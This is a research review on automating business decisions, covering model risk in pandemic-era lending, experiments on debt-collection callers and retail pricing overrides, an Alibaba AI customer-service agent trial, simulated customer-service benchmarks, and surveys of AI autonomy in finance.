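*Model risk* is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or is used in conditions it was not built for. The car-loan software may have been well built but still unreliable in 2020. US bank supervisors were concerned about model risk that summer. regreport.info's *Paper implies ‘significant source of risk’ for lenders* (2020) reports on research by Hua Kiefer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, and Tom Mayock of the University of North Carolina Charlotte. The research covers both traditional statistical models and machine learning, and implies that unstable models are a particular risk for firms that rely heavily on them to approve loans.

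Online lenders to small businesses rely on models more than most lenders do. They generally have no long relationship with a borrower and decide from credit scores, bank statements and similar data. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz studied a US platform that connects small firms with dozens of these lenders. In March 2020, applications reached twice their level of a year earlier, but an applicant's chance of receiving an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during the month. The number of loans made in the last week of March was 80.3% below its February level.

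The same three economists have given two different explanations for this collapse. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) attributes it mainly to model risk. Lenders barely changed the terms they offered to the firms most exposed to the pandemic, and didn't shift their lending towards applicants with better credit scores. On this account, they kept using their existing models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending.

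*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2021), an earlier paper on the same platform, attributed the drop in lending mainly to lenders' loss of funding. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow to lend or sell their loans to investors, and both sources of money can disappear when existing borrowers start to miss payments. Lenders with the riskiest customers dropped out first, as this explanation predicts. More cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom riskier lenders had turned down, so the applicants can't fully explain the drop.

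The lenders may have suddenly stopped making offers because they distrusted their models or because they had run out of funds, and the platform's data can't fully separate the two. The study also has no comparison group of similar lenders that used human judgement. Banks continued to lend, but they had deposits as well as loan officers. The study is therefore weaker evidence against automation than Khoei's, although it shows that a fully automated lender can fail its customers by refusing nearly everyone as well as by approving the wrong people.

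Whether automation reduces defaults overall depends on how often shocks come. Suppose software cuts defaults by 6.8% in an ordinary year, as in the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, and raises them by 55% in a year like 2020. The 55% is roughly Khoei's 2.6 points divided by an average 36-month default rate of 4.7%. Under these assumptions, software would reduce defaults overall if years like 2020 came less often than about one in nine. This calculation mixes different lenders and borrowers and leaves out wages and interest, so the answer for a real lender could be very different. A lender that tests its software only in good years has no estimate of how much it would raise defaults in a bad one.

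### Which borrowers to ring

Debt collectors can phone only a limited number of people a day, so someone has to choose whom to call. *Artificial Intelligence and Debt Collection* (Zhou and Wang, 2024) reports an experiment at a Dutch debt collection agency in which a predictive model made this choice. The trial's registry entry, *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024), has the same abstract and describes the same study, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

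In June 2020 the agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups. Collection officers decided whom to call in a group of 3,885, and the model decided in the other group of 3,954. The same team called both groups, so the trial isolated the choice of whom to call. The model's choices led to higher repayment with fewer calls. The trial doesn't show that software can make the calls, and *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues, found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones.

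Wang's *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming* describes a system that estimates how much a call would raise each borrower's chance of paying, then ranks borrowers by the size of that increase. Suppose a call would raise one borrower's chance of paying from 80% to 82% and another's from 20% to 35%. If they owe the same amount, the agency should call the second borrower first, even though the first is far more likely to pay. In a field experiment, this method substantially outperformed the schedule the business had used for years.

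The Dutch trial ran until January 2021, so the model did better than the officers during the pandemic. Some predictive models can therefore outperform people even during a shock. One possible reason is that the model used collectors' notes about borrowers, which could mention a lost job long before it affected a credit score. If so, the model depended on people continuing to talk to borrowers and write down what they heard.

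The agency designed and ran the trial itself, and Zhou registered it in June 2024, more than three years after it ended. Readers therefore can't use the registration to check that the researchers measured what they had planned to, which is why researchers normally register trials in advance.

An experiment outside business had the opposite result. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment in which Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly gave its analysts lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Managers at the agency use their discretion when matching cases to analysts, and the algorithm evidently didn't replace the benefit of that discretion. In a separate part of the experiment, giving a case a suggested completion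 date raised on-time completion by about 4 points, almost as much as the algorithm's lists had lowered it.

### Overrides in shops

Retailers often let software set prices or stock levels and allow staff to override it. An experiment can measure the value of those overrides by comparing products where the firm allows them with products where it doesn't.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of car spare parts. A data-driven tool recommended which parts to stop stocking, and merchants could overrule it. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

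Merchants lowered profits on mature parts and parts with falling sales, but raised them on parts with growing sales. A merchant may know that a car model is becoming popular before its spare parts have much sales history. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows. The retailer could therefore have kept the merchants' judgement for new parts and removed it for old ones.

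*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments run by Zalando, a German online fashion retailer. Zalando's software forecasts weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 levels of discount, then chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit. Category managers supervise the software. They see its prices and can override them, but they can only lower a price and must apply the same discount in every country. If a coat needs a 30% discount to sell in Spain but would sell at full price in Sweden, a manager who wants to clear the Spanish stock must also discount it by 30% in Sweden.

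In both experiments Zalando blocked the managers' overrides on randomly chosen groups of products without telling the managers. The first lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, Zalando included only the half of overrides that its software predicted would do worst. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and included overrides regardless of their predicted performance. Managers had overridden the price in about 7% of cases. The table shows how blocking an override affected the products concerned.

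| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: those expected to do worst | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: worse half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% figure is so large partly because these products earned so little with the overrides in place. For one half of them, profit with the overrides would have been negative. The second experiment is a better guide to the whole business. It found no evidence that removing every override would raise profit, and removing the better half of the overrides cut profit on the products they applied to by about a third.

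Zalando's software could distinguish the two halves in advance. For each override, it predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at its own price, then ranked the overrides by the difference. A firm could use this ranking to block the overrides predicted to reduce the margin most and allow the rest.

Huelden and colleagues suspect that the good overrides worked because the managers could ignore limits placed on the software. Zalando caps how far the software can change a price in a week and how large a discount it can set, in case a forecast is badly wrong. A manager who knows a style has gone out of fashion can cut its price at once. If this is right, looser limits on the software would leave managers less to add.

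Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando. The experiments were also short for a business that sells by the season. When blocking an override cuts sales by 65%, most of the goods that would have sold stay in the warehouse, and the firm may have to discount them more heavily later. Measuring only two weeks of profit could therefore make the software's higher prices look better than they were.

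### A salesperson and a model of her own prices

At a US metals retailer, 17 salespeople set prices for orders of aluminium and steel, often after talking to the customer. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used each salesperson's past prices to build a model that predicted her pricing. The model learned how her prices varied with the order's size, its cost and the customer, but not which prices customers had accepted, so it could only imitate her.

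The experiment ran for eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. For about 60% of them, the salesperson entered her price and then received an email with the model's price, and she could accept it, change it or keep her own. For the rest, she received a similar email without the model's price, which helps separate the effect of seeing that price from the effect of being prompted to reconsider her own.

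Average profit per order line was $105.11 with the model's price recommendation and $94.16 without it. Salespeople accepted the recommended price or moved towards it in only 19% of cases. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, while the profit on each accepted quote didn't change significantly.

A model that imitates a salesperson can do better than she does because it is consistent. If she prices two identical orders differently because she lost a sale that morning, the model averages out the effect of her mood and charges both customers her usual price. Defenders of automation cited inconsistency as one of the drawbacks of human judgement, and here is evidence that reducing it raised profit.

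The salesperson still set the final price in this experiment, so it didn't test full automation. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated full automation using a statistical estimate of which prices customers would accept. Letting the model set every price raised expected profit by 4.9% over the salespeople's own prices. Assigning each quote to either the model or the salesperson, depending on which was expected to do better, raised it by 7.8%. Both figures depend on how accurate the estimate of customers' behaviour is.

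In the simulation, the complex orders went to people, but on car loans people did worst on the complex cases. The difference may lie in what makes a case complex. An unusual metal order is hard for the model because the customer has told the salesperson something that isn't in the data, for instance that the job is urgent. A complex loan application is hard because its outcome is difficult to predict, and the underwriter may have little information beyond the file the model uses. A firm should therefore decide which cases to keep for people by what its staff know that isn't in the system's data, rather than by how difficult the cases are.

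### Short trials, refused customers and unpractised staff

None of these lending, collections or retail systems was a language model or an AI agent. As of October 2026, no published field experiment appears to have randomly assigned a bank's or retailer's credit, pricing or stock decisions to one. The existing results may not carry over, because part of the gain in the salesperson experiment came from giving the same answer to the same order, and a language model can give different answers to the same request.

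Staff may also behave differently once a trial becomes permanent. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers began to use this power only after two months, so an eight-day trial would have found no effect. At Zalando, the managers didn't know that the firm was blocking their prices, and they kept studying their products. If they knew, they might make less effort, as employees do in Athey and colleagues' model when an AI has authority. The firm would then lose the good overrides as well as the bad ones.

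The experiments mostly measure what the firm gains. A lender can observe defaults only on the loans it makes. If its software or an underwriter refuses someone who would have repaid, the mistake appears in neither the default rate nor the profit figures. *Rise of the Machines* therefore shows whether the software or the underwriters made more profitable loans, but it can't show which turned away more good borrowers. The Dutch trial counted borrowers who repaid as successes, even if they fell behind on rent to do so.

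Skill is also hard to measure while a trial is running. The car lender's underwriters still handled half of about 2 million applications, so they stayed in practice, and the lender could have gone back to them at any time. A lender that dismisses its underwriters because of the 10.2% gain loses that option. Like Khoei's software-only lenders, it would face the next shock with nobody trained to take over the applications.

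## Experiments and simulated tests of automated customer contact

In the experiments on loans and prices, most customers saw only the result of a decision, such as an interest rate or a discount, whether a person or software had chosen it. When software also talks to customers, it can annoy them even if it resolves their problem correctly, or it can fail to persuade them. Field experiments in China have measured both effects, and one experiment used an AI agent built on a language model.

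### An AI agent in Taobao's customer service

Taobao is the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers with a problem first use a rule-based chatbot. If the chatbot doesn't help, they text with a remote gig worker, who handles about three chats at once. In May 2024 Alibaba developed an AI agent to take over some of these chats. The agent works out the problem from the customer's orders and earlier messages, asks questions, and follows Alibaba's written procedures to resolve it.

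*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this agent from 15 to 31 August 2024. One of the paper's authors works for Alibaba. The data cover 647 workers and 680,676 chats, including chats from the two weeks before the trial. Alibaba labelled every chat as suitable or unsuitable for the agent, and 5.8% were suitable. For 302 randomly chosen workers, the agent answered the suitable chats while the worker supervised and could take over. The other 345 workers answered all their chats themselves. About 11,500 chats went to the agent.

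Suitable chats became 16.8% shorter, and their average rating fell by 0.412 on a five-point scale. The trial's best measure of whether a problem was solved is the share of customers who came back about it within seven days, which didn't change significantly.

That last result does not rule out a rise in repeat contacts. The best estimate was an increase of 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 5.2. When Wang and colleagues grouped the chats by hour instead of by day, the estimate was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The agent may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved, in a setting where 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact.

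### Who took over, and when

The agent finished 35% of its chats alone (its containment rate), and workers took over the rest. In a *technical escalation*, monitoring software detected a request that the agent couldn't handle. In an *emotional escalation*, the software detected that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service. In the remaining cases, workers stepped in on their own judgement before the software alerted them.

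One chat in the paper shows how a takeover can help. A customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent checked the refund and told her that it had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest of the money.

To measure each kind of takeover, Wang and colleagues matched every chat the agent had handled with a similar one in the control group. They matched on 12 variables, including the type of problem, the mood of the customer's first message and the worker's past ratings. The table gives the differences.

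| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | No significant change |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |

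The changes in duration are on a logarithmic scale, but Wang and colleagues read them directly as percentages, which works only for small changes. Converted properly, the 64.6% fall is about 48%, the 40.8% rise is about 50%, and the overall fall of 16.8% is about 15.5%.

Workers recovered the chats that failed for technical reasons, but these chats took longer. The emotional escalations had the worst ratings, but they were too few to explain most of the overall decline. Weighting the change in rating for each type of chat by its share of all chats suggests that about two-thirds of the decline came from chats the agent finished alone. These customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues attribute their low ratings to the agent's style of communication. A company that judged the agent by containment and repeat contacts would count these chats as successes.

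The figures in the table are less reliable than the overall results because Alibaba randomised the workers, but not which customers became angry. A customer who became angry with the agent is matched with one who began in the same mood but may have stayed calm. Some of the angry customers would have been angry with a person too, so the drop of 0.928 probably overstates the harm done by the agent. The figure for chats the agent finished alone may be biased in the agent's favour, because those were probably easy cases in which a person might have earned an above-average rating.

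### Why angry customers were hard to win back

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's frustration had built up. Technical escalations and unprompted takeovers came much earlier. The Financial Stability Board's example of a human on the loop was a chatbot that alerts staff when it detects frustration. At Taobao, alerts of this kind led to the worst outcomes, perhaps because they come only after the customer is already frustrated.

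Workers also made less effort after emotional escalations than after technical ones, sending an average of 8.9 messages compared with 10.0. They asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took less initiative, although they showed about as much empathy. A language model scored these qualities from the transcripts, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 chats.

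Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on customers they didn't expect to win back, which psychologists call *learned helplessness*. Some of the difference may simply be because a worker who takes over near the end of a chat has less left to say. Nobody randomised the timing of takeovers either, so although the trial is consistent with the advice to step in early, it doesn't prove that an earlier takeover would have improved the rating.

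Pay may have discouraged workers from stepping in at all. For unsuitable chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a bonus for quality. For suitable chats, it paid by volume, whether the AI agent or the worker did the work. A worker with three chats open had a financial reason to leave the agent alone and concentrate on the customers whose ratings affected the bonus. Pay doesn't explain why workers tried harder after technical escalations than after emotional ones, because both paid the same.

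### The chats left to people

The workers who supervised the agent did better in the chats they still handled themselves. Those chats became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Workers switched to other chats less often during them, and spent about six seconds less per chat away from the customer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent freed some of the workers' attention. The difference in bonuses could have encouraged workers to use that attention on the chats that earned them more.

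Unsuitable chats were 94.2% of the total, so this small improvement outweighed the large drop in the suitable ones. The average rating across all chats did not change significantly, and a manager who looked only at that average would have missed the 0.412-point fall in suitable chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the agent's share of chats passed about 18%, though the benefit to other chats might also grow as the agent took on more work.

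Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2%, or about 15 seconds. A rough calculation from the two groups' shares and percentage changes suggests that more than half of this reduction came from chats the agent never handled. The saving in wages is harder to estimate, because 15 seconds of chat takes less than 15 seconds of labour when a worker has three chats open, and the supervising workers didn't handle more chats at once than the others. The trial shows that service became faster, but not that Alibaba could run it with fewer people. Alibaba gave the agent to all workers the day after the trial ended.

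### An assistant for the worker instead

Alibaba also tested a language-model assistant that left the conversation to the worker. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company randomly gave some workers access to the assistant. At the start of a chat, it drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which workers could use, change or ignore. The chats were about returns, refunds, repairs and similar problems after a sale.

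Like the supervisors of the agent, workers with access to the assistant finished their chats faster, but the workers' ratings rose. Repeat contacts within three days didn't change significantly, so the assistant seems to have improved the conversation without solving more problems. After the opening stage, when the assistant was no longer active, workers kept replying faster and did more of the talking, while customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures.

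Weaker workers gained the most from access to the assistant, but among the fifth of workers with the highest earlier ratings, access lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues doubt that these top-rated workers trusted the tool too much, because they used it less than others did and were more sceptical of it. Those who did use it spent more time away from the customer's chat and replied more slowly later on, which suggests that it disrupted a routine that already worked.

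The two experiments suggest that customers prefer dealing with a person assisted by software to dealing with software backed up by a person. The comparison is loose because the assistant handled after-sales problems, while nearly three-quarters of the chats that the agent finished alone concerned payments. The two studies also counted repeat contacts over different periods. To show which arrangement was better, Alibaba would have had to randomly assign chats of the same kind to both.

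### AI callers and unpaid debts

A debt collector's call depends more on persuasion than a refund request does, because a borrower who has missed a payment, unlike a customer seeking a refund, may not want the conversation to succeed. The Dutch trial tested a model that chose whom to call, whereas Choi and colleagues studied software that made the calls.

A large online consumer lender in China introduced its automated calling software in 2018. The software spoke in a recognisably synthetic voice. It sorted what the borrower said into one of seven categories, such as asking for more time or denying the debt, and chose a reply from a script. These systems predate current language models, which can respond to excuses that a script doesn't cover.

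The lender's rules made two comparisons possible. The first is a regression discontinuity, the method Khoei used for car loans. The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with AI callers permanently, and gave larger debts to human callers by the sixth day after the due date. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below 300 yuan with those just above it. They measured the share of the overdue payment collected, counting money collected later as worth slightly less.

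The debts left to AI had brought in 9 percentage points less about a month after the due date, and 5 points less after a year. These gaps probably understate the difference between AI and human callers, because AI also made the calls for about 80% of debts just above the cutoff on the second and third days.

The second comparison was a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month the lender selected 10% of the borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. People called half of them from the start. AI called the other half on days two to five, and then people took over.

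| Days after the due date | Shortfall when AI called first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percentage points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points |

Human callers recovered most, but not all, of what AI had failed to collect. Four days of AI calls still had a measurable effect a year later. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers called only by people, 60% missed their next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for the AI group, and still 1.3 points higher at the twelfth payment.

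Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start would have the same effect. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend, or from an inexperienced person, also paid less at first, but they soon caught up. This suggests that being called by a machine has an effect of its own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because even the inexperienced callers collected far more than the AI did.

The two comparisons also suggest leaving different borrowers to AI. When AI kept the case permanently, the shortfall was largest among borrowers with low credit scores and only about 2 points among those with high scores, who may have needed only a reminder. When AI called for just four days, the lasting loss was largest among borrowers with high scores.

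### Promises to a machine

In the first call they answered, borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a person. But their conversations with the AI were about 31 seconds shorter, after adjusting for the time of day. Borrowers called by the AI were also 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment and 18 points less likely to pay that day, and they kept fewer of the promises they made. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine.

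Some of the human callers' advantage came from pressure on other people. The lender asks each borrower to name two "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, and collectors sometimes telephone them. Before April 2022, human callers in the randomised experiment had called these contacts far more often than AI had by the fourth day, when AI's shortfall was 13.3 points. The lender then banned such calls before the fifth day for both kinds of caller, and the shortfall was 9.4 points. AI was therefore worse at collecting even without these calls. But the calls may explain part of the 9-point gap on small debts, because human callers made them more often after the sixth day.

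Software upgrades in 2021 barely changed the total collected. The AI collected 3 percentage points more by the fifth day, but the people who took over on the sixth day then collected less because the AI had already dealt with some of the easier cases. A lender that measured only the AI's results would have concluded that the upgrades were worthwhile.

The upgrades mainly improved how well the AI recognised and understood speech, so they don't show what a current language model would achieve. Such a model could hold a more flexible conversation, but that may not help if borrowers pay less because they know no human is listening. Choi and colleagues also suggest that once people can't tell AI callers from human ones by ear, they may assume every caller is a machine and become less cooperative with human callers too.

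### Salaries against lost repayments

An AI call costs almost nothing, so a fair comparison must subtract human callers' wages from the money they collect. In the first ten days, callers earned a fixed salary equivalent to about 1.16 yuan per minute on the phone, plus roughly half a per cent of the money collected.

For small debts, AI still brought in less after this deduction, but from about eight months the difference was no longer statistically significant. For larger debts, where AI called for only four days, the difference had disappeared by the end of the year when each borrower counted equally, but AI was still behind by 0.39% of the overdue amount when each yuan did. That is about 4 yuan on the lender's average overdue payment of 1,128 yuan.

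This is an example of the break-even rule. Calling a borrower costs about the same regardless of the debt, but the loss from failing to persuade her grows with the amount she owes. If the 5-point gap after a year applied to every debt, a lender that left the case to AI would lose 5 yuan on a payment of 100 yuan and 50 yuan on a payment of 1,000 yuan.

The calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting, training and managing the lender's more than 2,000 callers, as well as their pensions. It also leaves out the cost of developing the software. If the missing staff costs exceeded the missing software costs by more than about 4 yuan a case, AI would be the better financial choice for the larger debts. But the calculation covers only the first overdue payment, so it leaves out the later payments that borrowers missed after AI had called them.

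### Feeling judged

Debt collection can also cause shame, which doesn't appear in a lender's accounts. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) studied how 3,514 people in several European countries, recruited through online survey platforms, reacted to the script of a phone call about an unpaid bill. Each person read a call with either a human or an AI assistant. Two of the three authors work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

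About 19% of people who read the script of a call with a human assistant felt stigmatised, compared with 11% of those who read the AI version. Other differences were small. About 90% rated the human call as fair, compared with 87% for the AI call, and 79% found the human assistant empathetic, compared with 75% for the AI. Trust in the information was nearly the same. People rated the AI call as slightly more efficient, but the scripts had given the human assistant longer waiting times and more pauses.

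The study's participants weren't borrowers under pressure. Most received about €1, they didn't need any experience of debt, and nobody asked them to pay anything. Both scripts ended with an agreed instalment plan, so the study couldn't test what happens when an AI misunderstands someone who can't pay.

The result on stigma still fits the Chinese evidence. A borrower who feels less judged by an AI caller may also feel less obliged to repay. Feeling less judged would then benefit the borrower but cost the lender money, and a lender that measured only repayments would miss the benefit to borrowers.

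### A simulated customer with a lost wallet

Field experiments take years to publish. Alibaba's agent dates from 2024 and the AI debt callers from before that. Simulated tests give faster results, because researchers can run a new model against the same customers in a few days. The best-known family of such tests for customer service began with *τ-bench* (2024), which covers online shopping and airlines. ("τ" is the Greek letter tau.)

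A second language model plays the customer. The test designers give it an identity and a goal, such as returning a delivered order. The agent being tested must talk with the customer and use software tools to look up and change records, while following the shop's written policy. The retail version contains 1,000 orders from 500 invented customers, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the records, according to *CAST* (2026). One rule forbids exchanging an item for a different type of product. A customer may exchange a blue water bottle for a larger one, but the agent must refuse to exchange it for a lamp.

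*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) includes a telecoms test in which the simulated customer also has tools, because a support agent often can't fix a phone without asking its owner to change a setting. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled everything themselves. An operator that tests its agent only on faults the agent can repair remotely would therefore overestimate how well it performs.

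The banking version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026), is set in a fictional bank with 698 internal documents on its products, procedures and tools. In earlier versions the agent receives the policy at the start, but here it has to search the documents for the rules and for 51 of the tools it may need. The average task depends on about 19 documents and requires between nine and ten tool calls.

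In one task, a customer who has lost the wallet containing her bank cards asks the agent to freeze one of them. The documents set special conditions for this card, and her recent transactions mean that the agent must cancel it instead. The agent has to find the rule, check the transactions, and explain why it won't do what she asked. Other tasks include surprises. For instance, after the agent has frozen three cards, the customer may mention that she found one of them in a jacket pocket.

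A program compares the bank's records at the end with the correct records, and the agent succeeds only if they match. An agent that froze the card would fail, however polite it was. For retail tasks in the second version, the agent must also have told the customer everything she needed to know (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 banking tasks on a single attempt. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, because even when Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best result was 39.7%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some agents settled on an early guess about what the customer wanted instead of asking. With one search method, GPT-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 but took roughly nine times as long.

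In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* still gave about 25% as the best published level. Newer models have since replaced both of these, so the figures may understate what a bank could buy in October 2026. Scores from the 2024 shopping tests are now only of historical interest, because today's models are very different and the test's designers have corrected some of the tasks.

### Succeeding every time

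A bank gets the same request from thousands of customers, so it needs to know whether its agent handles that request correctly every time. The tau tests measure this with *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged across all tasks.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row, called pass^8, is 0.9^8, or 43%. A second agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%, the average of 100% for the first half and 0.8^8, or about 17%, for the second.

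The second agent is more useful if a firm can identify the half of the tasks that the agent never fails, because the firm can then fully automate those and have a person review the rest. The firm can't divide the first agent's tasks this way, because one in ten of its answers is wrong whatever the request. Both agents have the same average success rate, and both would complete all eight tasks in a random selection of different tasks 43% of the time, so neither measure can distinguish them.

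Researchers estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

(ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts at a task has a pass^2 of 50%, because both attempts succeed in three of the six possible pairs.

In the banking test, no agent completed more than 13 of the 97 tasks four times in a row, a pass^4 score of 13.4%. That is low, but an agent with a 25.5% chance of success on every task would succeed four times in a row only 0.4% of the time. The best agents must therefore have handled a small group of tasks reliably and failed most of the others. A bank would have to find that group among its own requests by running each one many times before letting customers use the system.

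### Simulated customers and real ones

The tests contain mistakes. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that the original still contains some tasks that nobody could solve and some with no single correct answer, and that the original's method of combining scores overstates some models' performance. Developers can also contaminate the results by accident. In December 2025 the maintainers of a public ranking, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results because its demonstration file contained examples from the test.

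Sierra, the company behind the tau tests, builds and sells customer-service agents, so it has experience of real failures but also a stake in which skills the industry treats as important. The low banking scores at least don't suggest that Sierra made the test easy.

Even an accurate score gives a firm only the system's error rate, which is one of the figures it needs for the break-even rule. Two reviewers checked that every banking task could be solved, but this doesn't show how often ordinary bank staff would solve them under time pressure. The score also counts every failure the same, whether the agent sends a replacement card to the wrong address or closes an account that the customer needs to pay her rent.

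Shi and colleagues generated the fictional bank's documents from a single database and removed conflicts between them, so its rules are unusually consistent. A real bank may have documents that disagree, or exceptions that staff know about but nobody has written down. An agent that scores well in the test has shown it can apply consistent rules, but not that it can notice when the rules are wrong.

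Simulated customers also follow instructions and have no money at stake. Researchers have started to vary their behaviour, and *CAST* uses a version with more diverse personalities, but simulated customers still don't rate the conversation or decide whether to shop there again. The Taobao chats that the agent finished alone led to no more repeat contacts than those handled by people, so many of them would probably have passed a test based on final records, but their ratings were 0.858 points lower. Tests with simulated borrowers also end with the call, so they can't measure later effects like those in China, where the real borrowers were still missing more payments a year later.

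## Surveys of how far firms have gone and how many reverse

To learn how many firms let software decide alone, researchers have to ask managers, because an experiment can show only how well one system worked at one firm. The answers depend on what the managers know, how they interpret words like "autonomous", and what they are willing to admit. Some of the most detailed answers come from finance, where regulators have surveyed firms.

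### Decisions without people in UK finance

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of these firms' uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Most of the uses relied on older kinds of AI. Gradient boosting, a popular type of predictive model, made up 32% of all uses, while foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's assistants and agents, made up 17%.

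The 2% figure probably understates how often customers received a decision that nobody had looked at. The regulators separately classed systems as "semi-autonomous" if they make a range of decisions alone but involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Car lenders that leave only the unclear applications to analysts would fit this category, even though they fully automate the decision for every other applicant. The regulators classed 24% of the uses with automated decisions, or about 13% of all uses, as semi-autonomous.

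The regulators also counted uses of AI rather than decisions. Suppose a bank has 100 uses of AI. Two are fully autonomous fraud models that each screen 500,000 payments a day, and the other 98 each handle 1,000 decisions a day. The fully autonomous models would be 2% of the bank's uses but would account for 91% of its decisions.

The regulators published a new edition of their survey on 26 October 2026. By then generative AI, the category that includes language models, made up 56% of reported systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents, and 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) lists the powers firms had granted their agents. A firm can appear in more than one row.

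| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that certain actions need a person's approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2% in the last row represents roughly two firms. It can't be compared directly with the 2% from 2024, because the older figure was a share of all AI uses and this one is a share of firms with a particular kind of agent. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the regulators changed some of the questions and got responses from a different mix of firms.

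Full automation may be more common than the last row suggests, because an agent acting within predefined rules can also make decisions that nobody reviews. For example, it could refund any bank fee under £20 without anyone looking at the case. Firms are more cautious about which decisions they give to agents. DIGIT reports that 16% used agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within a year. No more than 9% used or planned to use them to approve outcomes for customers, initiate payments or execute trades.

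The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, published figures in June 2026 that seem to contradict the regulators'. It found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, CIO Dive reported. That is 58% of all the firms, compared with the regulators' 2%. Much of the gap may come from how autonomy is defined. If it includes acting within predefined rules, the nearest UK figure is 46%.

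The share of firms is also a poor guide to the share of customers affected. Lewis Silkin notes that ten respondents accounted for 43% of all AI systems in the UK survey and 62% of those that firms rated most important. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is a large bank, its agents could affect more people than the agents of the fifty smallest respondents combined.

### The euro area, shops and telecoms

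Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), reported in October 2026 that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. She described most current uses as having limited autonomy, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. In a survey of asset managers, 5% gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

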